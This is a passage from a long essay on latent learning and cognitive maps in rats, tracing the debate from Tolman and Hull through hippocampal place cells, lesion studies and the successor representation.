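In a second 1946 paper, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish started each rat from the north arm of a cross-shaped maze on some trials and from the south arm on others. For one group, the food stayed in the same arm, so the rats had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For the other group, the food changed arms with the start, so the same turn always led to it. The first group learned much faster. In Goodman's account, Tolman's laboratory concluded that rats find it simpler to head for a place than to make a particular turn.

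Blodgett, who had run the first latent learning experiment, soon got the opposite result with McCutchan at the University of Texas. They always started the rats from one arm and fed them in another, in plain surroundings with a single landmark, a ten-inch reflecting disc. When they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room, most rats ignored it and made their usual turn. Other laboratories found evidence for both sides, and for about a decade psychologists argued over whether rats were naturally place learners or response learners.

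In a 1957 review, the psychologist Frank Restle argued that rats were by nature neither place learners nor turn learners. "A rat in a maze will use all relevant cues," he wrote, and how much each kind of cue matters depends on what the maze provides and what the animal can sense. The results fit this well. Rats usually learn the place faster in rooms with plenty to see outside the maze, and the turn faster in bare surroundings. Restle thought it would be fruitless to run more experiments to settle which kind of learning was natural.

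Tolman had expected something similar. His 1948 lecture listed conditions he thought would leave a rat with only a strip map, including too few landmarks, too much practice on one route, and very strong hunger or frustration. Later experiments confirmed that sparse surroundings, long training and stress all favour turning responses, at least in many mazes. The original sunburst room was plain and dimly lit, so on Restle's account it was a bad place to look for a map. That may help explain why so many attempts to repeat the experiment failed, but it makes the success of Tolman's own rats more puzzling.

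Mark Packard and James McGaugh showed in 1996 that the same rat can learn both the place and the turn. They trained rats from a single start and then tested them from the opposite arm. Early in training, most rats headed for the place where the food had been, but after more training, most made the practised turn. Packard and McGaugh also used a drug to silence one of two brain areas temporarily. Silencing the hippocampus early in training removed the rats' preference for the place. Silencing the caudate nucleus, part of a region called the striatum, late in training made the rats head for the place again. The well-trained rats had therefore kept their knowledge of the place even though they no longer used it.

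These experiments are good evidence that rats learn more than which way to turn, but the results can be explained without a comprehensive map. Tolman's place learners had practised the routes from both starts, so neither route was new to them. In Packard and McGaugh's test the start was new, but a rat could have approached a familiar object near the correct arm. The same explanation could apply to Blodgett's disc, and running towards a single object can be a stimulus-response habit.

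### When is a shortcut really new?

In 1996 A. T. D. Bennett reviewed the evidence for shortcuts in animals and gave three ways an animal could appear to use a map without having one. The animal may have travelled the route before without the researcher knowing. It may recognise a familiar landmark from a new position and go towards it. Or it may use *path integration*, keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled and working out the straight line between two points. Bennett thought researchers should stop using the term "cognitive map" because they had not ruled out these simpler explanations.

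Honeybees illustrate the second explanation. James Gould reported in 1986 that bees flew directly between two feeding sites by a route they had never used. Other researchers could reproduce the result only when bees at one site could see prominent landmarks near the other.

A rat could have solved the sunburst maze by path integration, adding up its movements during training without storing how any other places were related. By the dimensions that Tolman and colleagues give, the training route ended about 54 inches ahead of the centre of the table and 42 inches to the right. The direct line to that point is about 38 degrees to the right of the alley, and path 6 was 40 degrees to the right. The four blind rats that preferred the shortcut fit this explanation. But such estimates are never exact, so path integration should also have sent some rats down paths 5 and 7. It explains the gap in Tolman's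 results as poorly as the map does.

Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to control what animals know before the test. Chapuis, Durup and Thinus-Blanc (1987) let hamsters explore two separate outer paths of a kite-shaped maze and gave only some of them experience of a link between the two. Exploring the outer paths was not enough for the hamsters to take shortcuts later. Stanton, Wilson and Foreman (2003), in *Human shortcut performance in a computer-simulated maze*, found the same with people in a virtual copy of the maze.

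Grieves and Dudchenko reported the clearest negative result for rats in 2013. Their rats failed to take a new shortcut but could take one they had used before. We would expect this on Bennett's first explanation, and it shows why it is important to know where an animal has already been. In 1996, Simon Benhamou also reported finding no evidence of cognitive mapping in rats, and argued against assuming that mammals have maps at all.

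Other evidence suggests that animals can find new shortcuts. Before the sunburst experiment, Karl Lashley had seen rats climb out of the alleys of his maze and run straight across the top to the food. Wayne Dennis found that his rats ran directly to the food box when he removed the maze walls. These rats clearly weren't repeating a chain of turns, but they may have seen or smelled where to go, and neither experimenter was mainly studying shortcuts. In the 1980s and 1990s, experimenters reported new shortcuts in rats, dogs, monkeys and pigeons, though Bennett's alternative explanations could still account for many of these cases. A 2020 study found that fruit bats flew home by direct routes that appeared to be new. Kim considers these shortcuts real but allows that the bats may have used some landmark the researchers didn't know about.

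Rats can therefore do more than repeat a learned sequence of turns. They can head for a goal from a new starting point when there are enough landmarks, and after long practice they may still know where the goal is even when they make the habitual turn. There is much less evidence that they spontaneously work out a completely new route from a comprehensive map, and the sunburst experiment should no longer count as a demonstration that they do. Duvelle and Grieves still accept the wider theory of cognitive maps because of other behavioural experiments and recordings from the hippocampus, where some cells fire when a rat is in a particular place.

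## Did these results defeat stimulus-response theory?

Clark Hull's theory could not explain latent learning in the form he gave it in his 1943 book *Principles of Behavior*. The trouble lay in *habit strength*, his measure of how firmly learning has connected a response to a stimulus. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) reproduce his equation for it in a paper on the theoretical terms that psychologists use. Without two terms for timing, it is

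H = M × (1 − e^(−kw)) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here N is the number of times reinforcement has followed the response, w is the amount of reinforcement each time, M is the greatest possible habit strength, and k and i are constants. Each bracketed term is 0 when its variable is 0 and approaches 1 as the variable grows. A rat that has never been reinforced therefore has no habit. According to this equation, Tolman and Honzik's late-rewarded rats should have begun to learn the maze only when they found food on day 11, and should then have improved about as slowly as the always-rewarded rats had from day 1.

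### Turning up the incentive

Hull later took the amount of reward out of habit strength. In his last book, published in 1952, it determined a separate quantity called *incentive*. A simplified version of the new theory is

E = D × K × H

where D is drive, such as hunger, K is incentive, and H is habit strength. E is *reaction potential*, the animal's tendency to make the response at that moment. Suppose a hungry rat has a drive of 1 and has somehow acquired a habit strength of 0.6 for the correct turn at a junction. While the end box is empty, its incentive is only 0.1, so E is 0.06. Once it has found food there, K rises to 0.9 and E to 0.54. The tendency to make the correct turn has grown ninefold overnight, although the habit is no stronger and the rat has no map.

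This explains why a rat might suddenly run faster, but Tolman and Honzik counted errors, and a greater incentive should also make the rat keener to enter blind alleys. Hull answered this objection by assuming that reaction potential fluctuates from moment to moment and that the animal makes whichever response is stronger at the time. Suppose the habit of turning into the blind alley has a strength of 0.4, and the reaction potentials for the two competing responses vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.1.

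| | Before food (K = 0.1) | After food (K = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Average E for the correct turn (H = 0.6) | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Average E for the blind alley (H = 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Chance of the correct turn | 56% | 90% |

Before the rat finds food, the fluctuations almost hide the difference between the two habits. Afterwards the difference is nine times as large, and errors at this junction fall from 44% to 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a stimulus-response theory can predict the sudden improvement that made latent learning famous.

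Moving the amount of reward from habit to incentive changed some of the theory's predictions, although MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that the four variables in Hull's full 1943 equation could be grouped in 15 equivalent ways without changing any. If a rat gets the same reward throughout training, the old and new theories can give the same learning curve. They differ when the reward changes partway through, because in the new theory the rat keeps its habit and only its incentive changes. The new theory also implies that performance should collapse quickly when the food disappears, and Tolman and Honzik had seen errors rise in a group whose food they took away.

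### What built the habit?

The calculation assumes that the rat already has a stronger habit of turning the right way. That habit needs an explanation, because the rat had never found food in the maze.

Hull still believed that only reinforcement could build a habit, but in his 1952 theory the habit's strength depended on the number of reinforcements, regardless of their size. Ten trivial rewards would build as strong a habit as ten meals. Escaping from a dead end or leaving the maze after a run might therefore be enough reinforcement for a rat to learn the maze, and the small incentive would explain why the never-rewarded rats improved only slightly.

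In the 1950s Kenneth Spence proposed that, when animals learn for rewards such as food, habit strength depends simply on how often they have made the response in the presence of the stimulus. He argued that reward affected performance only through incentive. Spence thus accepted that rats could learn without reinforcement but still held that they learned connections between stimuli and responses.

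He also added drive and incentive instead of multiplying them, so that E = (D + K) × H. This makes the sudden improvement harder to explain. With the same numbers as before, E for the correct turn rises only from 0.66 to 1.14. For a ninefold increase, K would have to reach 8.9, nearly nine times the strength of the rat's hunger.

Edwin Guthrie had never thought that learning required food. In *Tolman on Associative Learning*, he gave his own analysis of an experiment that Tolman had presented as evidence against conditioning, in which rats learned to pull in a pan of food by a string. Tolman answered in *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* that he did not see how conditioning could ever explain latent learning, in which rats learn before they make many correct responses. Guthrie still had to explain why the unrewarded rats performed poorly. One could argue that eating in the end box changed the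 stimuli acting on the rat the next day, but this is an explanation only if one can say which stimuli changed and why they favoured the correct turns.

### Expecting food with the mouth

Hull and Spence also needed to explain how food at the end of a maze could affect a rat at the beginning. They relied on what Hull called the *fractional anticipatory goal response*. A rat that eats in the end box chews, swallows and salivates. Small parts of this behaviour become connected to the sights and smells of the box, and similar cues earlier in the maze then set them off. The rat feels its own slight movements, and these sensations are further stimuli that can influence its next turn. The rat behaves as if it expected food, but the theory uses only stimuli and responses to explain this.

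Hull developed this mechanism in a series of papers he began in 1929, rather than inventing it to explain away latent learning. Abramson notes that one of the papers was titled "Knowledge and purpose as habit mechanisms". MacCorquodale and Meehl admired the series, and thought that Neal Miller had already reported some direct evidence of the responses Hull proposed in 1935.

Stimulus-response theorists have to assume more about the anticipatory response to explain some experiments than others. Spence and Lippitt trained sated rats with food on the left and water on the right, and the rats ran equally often to both sides. Their habits of turning left and right should have been about equally strong, so a general rise in incentive could not explain why the rats went left when hungry. They must have anticipated food on one side and water on the other. But they had not been hungry or thirsty in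 training, so a stimulus-response theorist has to assume that merely coming across food made a sated rat start making eating movements. To explain why thirsty rats in other experiments failed to learn where the food was, the theorist has to assume that they made no such movements, or that stronger drinking movements interfered. Both assumptions may be true, but unless someone measures the movements, the theory can explain either result after the fact.

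Tolman and Honzik's results are also hard to explain with an anticipatory response. A single meal would connect the response to the cues in the end box, but on their next run the rats made fewer errors throughout the 14-unit maze. The early junctions might have set off the response if they looked or smelled enough like the end box, but then the blind alleys probably did too, and the response would have given the rats little help in avoiding them.

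### What the repairs cost

Separating incentive from habit improved Hull's theory. It explained why performance could change faster than learning, and it predicted what would happen when an experimenter raised or lowered the reward. Spence's rule was also testable, since an experimenter can count how often a rat makes each turn. But the rule allowed rats to learn without reward, which was the claim that had made latent learning controversial. In *Edward Chace Tolman*, a memoir of his former teacher, Ritchie (1964) credits Tolman with exposing the confusions in the belief that learning requires rewards. That is a fairer claim than saying he refuted stimulus-response theory as a whole.

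Hull's appeal to hidden reinforcement was harder to test. In 1950 Meehl discussed an old complaint that psychologists could measure the strength of a reinforcement only by the amount of learning it produced. A theorist who infers that a rat was reinforced because it learned can't then use the reinforcement to explain the learning. The passage Meehl quotes also suggests a partial solution, which is that something reinforcing in one situation, such as food, should also be reinforcing in others. By this standard, someone who thinks leaving a maze is reinforcing should be able to show that rats will learn a quite different response in order to be taken out of one.

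MacCorquodale and Meehl's experiment on blind alleys was a reasonable attempt to find the hidden reinforcement. The explanation that removal from the maze was the reinforcement was weaker, because Buxton took his rats out at many different points and they still learned. A defender of stimulus-response theory could reply that exploring is itself rewarding. But since a rat can't learn a maze without exploring it, no experiment could then show learning without reinforcement, and the claim that reinforcement is necessary would be untestable.

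### Summaries and hidden machinery

MacCorquodale and Meehl thought psychologists were confusing two kinds of theoretical term. An *intervening variable* only summarises relations between observed conditions and observed behaviour. A *hypothetical construct* also refers to something thought to exist or happen inside the organism.

They draw a comparison with electricity. To say that a wire has a certain resistance is to say how much current will flow through it at a given voltage, so anyone who accepts the measurements must accept the resistance. An electron, by contrast, is supposed to be a thing, and statements about electrons could be false even if every measurement so far agreed with them.

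If habit strength is a name for part of Hull's equation, it "exists" whenever the equation fits the data, and the only other question is whether the name is convenient. But if Hull means a change in the rat's nervous system, he could be wrong about it even if his equation predicts the rat's behaviour perfectly. MacCorquodale and Meehl classed habit strength as an intervening variable, although Hull occasionally mentioned nerves. They classed the anticipatory goal response as a hypothetical construct. They accepted hypothetical constructs, which sciences such as physics need. Hull had required theorists to tie their variables to both observable conditions and observable behaviour. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought this too strict, because it would exclude Hull's own very fruitful idea of anticipatory responses.

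However, they asked that a hypothetical construct be compatible with findings in other sciences. Their example of a failure was Freud's libido, which began as a general term for sexual needs and later acquired the properties of a fluid that could be dammed up, although the nervous system has no structure that could carry such a fluid.

Tolman's map was open to a similar suspicion. In this paper MacCorquodale and Meehl said Tolman used almost no hypothetical constructs, and they listed his "demand", roughly how much an animal wants a goal, as a proper intervening variable. But "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" came out in the same journal that year, and if the map in that lecture is something in the rat's brain, it is a hypothetical construct and needs properties that brain processes could have. Tolman hardly described any such properties.

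### How does a map move a rat?

By 1954 MacCorquodale and Meehl had become more critical. Delmore quotes their verdict that Tolman's experiments embarrassed the stimulus-response theorists, but that his arguments for maps were obscure and relied on metaphors to "bridge over some very serious axiomatic gaps". One obvious gap was between what a rat knows and what it does, since a map in its head doesn't by itself explain why it turns left.

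Years before the lecture on maps, Guthrie had complained that Tolman's theory did not specify what the rat would do. In *The Psychology of Learning*, first published in 1935, he joked that Tolman had left the rat "buried in thought" at the choice point, with nothing in the theory to explain how it got to the food. Hull's theory had its faults, but it did specify what the rat would do, because each habit was a tendency to make a particular response and the rat acted on the strongest one.

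The objection is partly unfair to Tolman. *Ambivalent Tolman* explains that he argued in 1933 that an animal perceives objects together with what it can do with them and what will follow. His example was a chair that, if sat on, will lead to rest. A rat that knew many things of this kind could work out that turning left leads to an alley and that going down the alley leads to food. If a hungry rat also does whatever it expects to lead to food, its map can guide its movement. In 1938 Tolman also tried to set out what determines whether a rat goes left or right at a junction, in a paper that *Edward Tolman*, a University of Texas at El Paso course page, describes as his most systematic account of intervening variables.

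Even so, Tolman never stated a rule precise enough to predict a particular rat's choices from its map. He did not say how detailed the map was, how far ahead the rat could look, or what the rat would do if a habit and the map conflicted. Later supporters of cognitive explanations took the problem seriously. *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, admits that nobody had proved simpler accounts of behaviour impossible. The book tries to fill the gap Guthrie identified between knowledge and action with "plans", which are ordered sets of instructions.

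### Herald or behaviourist?

Most psychologists and philosophers now remember Tolman as a forerunner of cognitive psychology, the study of how minds store and use information. Delmore finds this view in textbooks, in neuroscience papers and in David Carroll's 2017 biography, which says Tolman's lecture on maps expressed a belief in real but unobserved mental processes. On this reading, Tolman had to break with behaviourism because of the maze results.

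Delmore thinks Tolman remained a behaviourist all his life and used maps as a way to describe the causes of behaviour. He argues that Tolman's lecture, with its contrast between a switchboard and a map room, continued an old quarrel over whether psychology could be reduced to physiology. In the 1870s the philosopher Alexander Bain had compared the brain to a system of telegraph wires, and William James had replied that the mind has a "middle department" that transforms what comes in from the senses. Tolman studied at Harvard under followers of James, and in 1922 he was already calling for a behaviourism that would be more than physiology.

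Delmore's most striking evidence is a diagram from an article Tolman published in 1949. Part of it is labeled "Cognitive Map", but the diagram shows a person who wants sex and is held back by punishment, not a maze or any other place. His frustration turns into aggression, which he directs at outsiders to win social approval. This matches the end of the lecture, where Tolman blamed narrow maps for prejudice and war. The diagram does look like a psychologist's chart of causes rather than a copy of anything in the person's head. But Tolman could have used the same phrase for both, and a theorist can also draw a diagram of something he believes is real.

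*Ambivalent Tolman* agrees with much of this but finds that Tolman wavered more. In 1933 the psychologist Kurt Koffka complained that Tolman wanted purposes and expectations to be real, yet treated them as fictions within a logical system. The historian Laurence Smith thinks that Tolman at first believed purposes could be observed directly in behaviour, and between 1925 and 1935 came to believe they had to be inferred from it. In 1949, the year of the diagram, Tolman argued that psychology needed hypothetical constructs as well as intervening variables. Ten years later he again described his concepts as aids to his own thinking.

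This makes it hard to accept Delmore's claim that Tolman was unwavering, but the story that he suddenly converted in 1948 is no more convincing. Tolman seems to have wanted to talk about what rats know without having to say what that knowledge consists of. His intentions do not settle whether his rats had maps, but given them, we should be careful about citing him as the discoverer of an inner model when he was so unsure whether he was describing one.

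### How the argument ended

Judging by the dates alone, latent learning is unlikely to have overthrown stimulus-response theory. Blodgett published his experiment in 1929, and Sharp describes the tradition of Hull and Spence as dominant in behavioural psychology for much of the period from the 1940s through the 1960s. Spence reportedly trained 74 doctoral students. The results changed the theory and occupied its defenders for two decades, but no experiment settled the dispute. Robert Jensen describes it as ending in a stalemate, with researchers moving on because they no longer expected to resolve it.

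Some of the decline came from within. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, a former student of Spence, published an equation for conditioning in which learning depends on surprise:

ΔV = β × (λ − ΣV)

Rescorla and Wagner's rule can be written ΔV = β(λ − ΣV), where ΔV is the change in how strongly a signal is associated with an outcome such as food, β is a learning rate, λ is the most association the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.2, and an animal has already learned that a tone predicts food, so the tone's strength is 1. If the experimenter now adds a light, the light gains 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0, however often it comes before food. Without the earlier training, the light and the tone would each have gained 0.2 on the first trial. Experiments had already found this effect, known as blocking. They showed that events can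 occur together repeatedly without the animal learning to connect them, contrary to the simplest theories of association. Rescorla and Wagner improved the theory of association rather than replacing it with cognitive maps.

Sharp thinks two other developments mattered more to the debate between associative and cognitive theories: the discovery of brain cells that respond to an animal's location, and work on artificial neural networks in the 1980s, which showed that large numbers of simple connections could carry out complex cognitive tasks. If she is right, both sides were wrong to assume that a system built from connections could not also contain something like a map.

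Historians also commonly credit events outside the study of animal learning with the decline of stimulus-response theory. Computers were working examples of machines whose behaviour depends on stored information, which made inner representations seem less mysterious to psychologists. The linguist Noam Chomsky's hostile 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's book on language persuaded many readers that learned responses could not explain how people speak.

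But Chomsky was criticizing Skinner, whose theory was not the one Tolman's rats had tested. Skinner studied how reinforcement changes the frequency of behaviour, and he did not try to explain the change by connections forming inside the animal. Guthrie gave him a separate chapter from Hull and Spence in the revised edition of *The Psychology of Learning*, and MacCorquodale and Meehl report that Skinner felt closer to Tolman than to Hull. Skinner still had to describe how, in latent learning, earlier unrewarded runs alter the effect of the first food. But he made no claims about what happens inside a rat, so finding a map there would not have contradicted him.

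## Did recordings from the brain find Tolman's map?

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky, at University College London, published recordings from single cells in the hippocampus of rats moving freely on a platform. Eight of the 76 cells fired only, or fired most, when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way. Researchers now call these *place cells* and call the area where a cell fires its *place field*. Tolman had said almost nothing about what his map might consist of in the brain, so place cells were an important candidate.

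In their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued that place cells together form a fairly literal map, which would record distances and directions between places in a framework that stays fixed while the animal moves. They thought other parts of the brain handled routes, by learning to approach a certain cue or make a certain turn. This theory was easier to test than Tolman's. If it is right, a rat that loses its hippocampus should lose the map but still be able to follow routes.

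Sharp, who spent much of her career recording from these brain areas, calls the discovery of place cells "stunning support" for Tolman. Her own work showed a more complicated system than a single map. Cells in the subiculum, next to the hippocampus, kept the same spatial pattern across environments, while hippocampal cells formed a different map for each one.

A literal map also needs a scale. In 2005 May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and their colleagues in Norway described *grid cells* in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a pattern of equilateral triangles across the whole floor. A rat could in principle use this regular spacing to measure distance, but the triangles become distorted in enclosures with slanting walls, so the measurements would not always be accurate.

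### Reading a position from many cells

A single place cell is a poor guide to an animal's position because it may occasionally fire outside its place field and stay silent on some passes through it. The combined activity of many cells gives a much better estimate. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) recorded about 605 hippocampal cells per session in mice running along a two-metre virtual track. On average, 141 of the cells had place fields, which were spread over the whole track.

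To decode an animal's position, a researcher first measures how often each cell fires in each place. She then takes a new second of activity and works out how probable each place is:

P(place | spikes) ∝ P(place) × (f₁^n₁ × e^(−f₁)) × (f₂^n₂ × e^(−f₂)) × …

Here f₁ is the average number of times cell 1 fires per second in that place, and n₁ is the number of times it fired in this particular second. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently and at random around their averages.

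Suppose cell 1 fires four times a second at the start of a track and once a second at the end, and cell 2 does the reverse. In a new one-second recording, cell 1 fires once and cell 2 fires three times. The score for the start is 4¹ × 1³ = 4, and the score for the end is 1¹ × 4³ = 64. The exponential terms are the same for both places and cancel out. If the animal spends equal time in both places, the probability that it is at the end is 64/68, or 94%. In 1993 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 73 to 148 cells at once and used their firing to follow rats' movements in this general way.

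Decoding a rat's position from its place cells resembles training a probe on a language model. Most place cells keep their fields when an experimenter turns off the lights with the rat already in the enclosure, so the decoder isn't relying only on what the rat can see at that moment. But, as with a probe, successful decoding doesn't show that the rat uses the information or has stored how places are connected.

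Rats' behavior at junctions provides more suggestive evidence. They often hesitate and look back and forth, which psychologists call *vicarious trial and error*. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, rats that do this more learn better, and they do it less as training goes on. Place cell activity at junctions is also consistent with the rat exploring its options internally, and hippocampal damage abolishes the looking back and forth. Rats may therefore be thinking at the choice point, as in Guthrie's joke about a rat buried in thought.

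### Damaging the hippocampus

*Morris water maze* (Morris, 2008) describes the usual test of whether rats need the hippocampus to find places. Morris developed it at the University of St Andrews to investigate what place cells are for. A rat swims in a pool of cloudy water, up to two metres across, until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. It starts from different points around the edge, so it cannot rely on one sequence of turns. The experimenter later removes the platform and lets the rat swim for a minute. A well-trained rat repeatedly crosses the place where the platform was, but rats with hippocampal damage do poorly.

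Damage could also make a rat worse at seeing the room or less eager to get out of the water. Experimenters check for this by making the platform visible, though Morris is unsure how sensitive that check is. A version with a movable platform gives clearer evidence. The platform rises only after the rat has swum near the right place for some time, so rats learn to search one small area. When experimenters temporarily silenced the hippocampus of trained rats, the rats still searched a small area, but in the wrong part of the pool, because they remembered how to search but not where.

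In another version, the platform moves to a new place each day. Normal rats find it much faster on the day's second trial than on the first. Rats with complete hippocampal lesions never show this one-trial learning, even after long training and with only a short wait between trials.

Kosaki, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of the Hippocampus in Passive and Active Spatial Learning*, used a design closer to latent learning. They placed rats directly on a hidden platform in one corner of a square pool with three white walls and one black wall. After 31 placements of 30 seconds each, the rats swam in the pool for the first time, with no platform in it. The 11 rats with intact brains strongly preferred the correct corner. The eight with hippocampal lesions spent no more time there than the average for the other corners, although they preferred it to one of the white corners. After four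 sessions of swimming to the platform, both groups preferred the correct corner.

The rats with lesions could therefore learn to reach the platform by swimming to it, but apparently not by sitting on it and looking around. This is roughly the division between map and route that O'Keefe and Nadel proposed. Kosaki and colleagues describe it as the difference between linking surrounding stimuli to a goal and linking stimuli to responses. But in their later experiment, rats with lesions could not learn to swim to a panel of a particular length, even with active training, so the hippocampus may also matter for judging length or distance.

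Intact rats do not always learn much from such placements. In *Rats Repeatedly Placed on a Hidden Platform Learn but Quickly Forget*, Jacobs, Zaborowski and Whishaw report that rats needed 10 to 15 placements before they swam directly to the platform, and that a delay of as little as two hours removed the benefit. That is a very short time for a map to last, although these rats had already been trained in a different pool and were learning a second one.

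Rats with brain damage can also find the platform in other ways. Eichenbaum, Stewart and Morris (1990), in *Hippocampal representation in place learning*, cut the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus to other parts of the brain, and trained the rats so that they could link the platform to one particular route. These rats learned quickly, only slightly behind normal ones. But they often had great difficulty when they started from new points, while normal rats still swam to the platform. New starting points are a better test of a map than the original route because a rat can follow a familiar route without a map, which is also why Tolman needed detours.

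But the loss of the map may not be complete. Morris notes that rats with lesions can search quite accurately after extensive training, particularly if part of the hippocampus has survived. In *Evidence of allocentric spatial learning in male rats with large lesions*, Webb, Paquette and colleagues (2026) classified the swimming paths in existing records of 53 rats with lesions and 15 controls. They report evidence that even rats with large lesions learned where the platform was relative to fixed cues in the room, a kind of learning that the literal map theory assigns to the hippocampus.

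The ordinary lesion result also has a rival explanation. Commins, in *Hippocampal contribution to vector model hypothesis during cue-dependent navigation*, argues that a rat learns by association the platform's distance and direction from a visible cue. Hippocampal lesions disrupt this learning too. With a few such associations, a rat could find the platform from many starting points without a map of the whole pool, so a rat's failure after a lesion doesn't prove that it has lost a map.

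### Switching on a place

Lesions show what an animal can't do without the hippocampus. Robinson and colleagues tested whether activity in particular place cells guides behaviour. They held mice by the head in front of a virtual track and trained them to stop in a reward zone, wait three seconds and lick at least three times for sugar water. A mouse failed the trial if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the wall at the end of the track. The mice got 61% of trials right.

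The mice carried genes that made their hippocampal cells glow when active and fire in response to light. The experimenters could therefore find the place cells for the reward zone or the start of the track and activate some of them whenever the mouse reached the middle. On average, only about 15 of the reward-zone cells responded, and they responded less strongly than they did naturally.

Activating reward-zone cells made the mice lick too early. The effect was statistically significant across 12 sessions with eight mice (p = 0.0098), and it was larger when more of the chosen cells responded. After stimulation of start-zone cells had ended, the mice ran past the reward zone more often than they did in sessions with reward-zone stimulation (p = 0.018), as if they were still nearer the start. Activating a larger number of cells that weren't place cells had neither effect.

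This is good evidence that place cells influence what a mouse does, and the method resembles an intervention on a language model. Cells active in the reward zone might signal that sugar water is coming rather than where the mouse is, which could explain the early licking, but running too far is harder to explain that way. Some cells outside the recorded area probably responded to the light too, but that was also true when the experimenters activated the other cells.

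It is less clear how so few cells had this effect. Robinson and colleagues found that activating place cells suppressed other place cells normally active there, so the stimulation may have weakened the mouse's correct sense of its position. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) activated hippocampal cells that had been tagged as linked to a memory. Both tagged and untagged cells changed their firing, but place fields and the relations between pairs of cells stayed the same, so the network did not simply adopt the imposed pattern. Activating a few cells may therefore not activate the memory or the representation of a place that the experimenter intended.

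There is similar evidence from the medial entorhinal cortex, which contains grid cells. *A consistent map in the medial entorhinal cortex supports spatial memory* reports that mice that performed well on a four-metre track had more consistent activity there from run to run than mice that performed poorly. From experiments that used light to alter neural activity, the paper concludes that this consistency is necessary for spatial memory. In both studies, though, the mice ran along a single track. A strip map would have been enough to solve the task, so the results can't show that the animals had a comprehensive map.

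### A table that looks like a map

What could the hippocampus store, if not distances and directions? One candidate is the *successor representation*, which the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It is a table of how often an animal can expect to visit each place from each other place, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = the expected value of Σ γᵗ × [1 if the animal is at s′ after t steps, otherwise 0]

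The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and t starts at 0, so the present place counts as 1. To find the value of being at s, the animal multiplies each entry in the row for s by the reward at the corresponding place and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

In a hypothetical maze with one-way doors, two branches lead from the start A to the goal G. The left branch runs through B and B2, and the right branch runs through C, C2 and C3. A rat at B is two steps from G, so with a discount of 0.5 per step, its entry for G is 0.5² = 0.25. At C it is three steps away, so the entry is 0.5³ = 0.125.

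The rat can learn these numbers without any food. Each time it moves, it replaces the row for the place it just left with half of the row for the place it reached, then adds 1 to the entry for the place it left. A real learner would usually move only part of the way towards the new numbers. On its first run down the left branch, the rat learns that B2 leads to G. On its second run, it copies half of that entry into the row for B.

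While there is no food, every place is worth 0 and the rat has no reason to prefer either branch. If it then finds food worth 8 at G, B is immediately worth 8 × 0.25 = 2 and C is worth 1. The rat goes left without learning step by step which turns lead to food. This is latent learning, and it works the same way if the experimenter simply feeds the rat in the goal box, as Seward did.

Now an experimenter blocks the passage from B2 to G. The rat discovers the block at B2 and updates only that row.

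| Place | Entry for G | Value without food | Value with food worth 8 | Value after the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B2 | 0.5, then 0 after the block | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Back at A, the rat still goes left because the row for B hasn't changed. It has to go from B to B2 again before it can correct the value of B. A rat that stored the individual connections would instead delete the link from B2 to G, search both branches from A, find that the left one no longer leads to the food, and go right on its next run. Computer scientists call this second method *model-based* and contrast it with *model-free* methods, which store only how good each action has turned out to be.

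The successor representation therefore passes the test that made latent learning famous but fails a simple detour test. The rat could avoid this failure by replaying the step from B to B2 in memory while resting, which would update the row for B without the rat walking there. Hippocampal cells replay sequences of places, so a brain might combine the table with some stored steps.

Recordings from place cells can't easily show which of these the rat has. In 2017 Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that place cells encode the successor representation. In the example, a cell for G would fire most at G, half as much at B2 and C3, and a quarter as much at B and C2. Its field would stretch back along the approach to the goal, and place fields on one-way tracks do tend to stretch backwards with experience. A decoder could read the rat's position from such cells just as it could from a literal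 map.

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapt better when rewards change than when the connections between states change. The successor representation predicts this difference, but people did adapt to some changes in the connections, so they must have used something else as well. In 2022 William de Cothi and colleagues compared the paths of rats and people with those of simulated learners in an arena where barriers kept moving. Both species moved most like the learner that used a successor representation, though people's paths also had some features of model-based search. So rats may find many detours without storing anything as flexible as the map that O'Keefe and Nadel described.

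### Does it matter how the rat first explored?

The successor representation depends on what the animal usually does as well as on the maze's layout. If the rat in the example always goes left from A, the entry for G at A is 0.5³ = 0.125. If it goes left and right equally often in the same maze, the entry is 0.094. A list of connections would be the same in both cases, as long as the rat had walked through every passage.

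Two experiments suggest that early habits of exploration affect what rats learn later. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) describe one of them in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*. They attribute it to Karn and Munn, but the paper they cite is the 1946 study by Karn and Porter. One group of rats explored a maze on five days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the empty place where food would later be. Another group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed the rats from wherever they were. The first group later learned to find the food fastest. The second did less well, but still better than rats that had not explored. However, Croake had noted that the advantage he counted in this study was not significant.

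In 1982 Sutherland and Linggard exposed rats to a hidden platform in a water maze before training. For one group the platform was where it would be during training, for another it was somewhere else, and a third group was exposed to a pool in a different room. The first group learned the location much faster than the others. The rats exposed to the wrong location were slower at first than those from the other room, but quickly overtook them after learning the correct one. They had evidently learned something useful about the pool as well as the wrong location.

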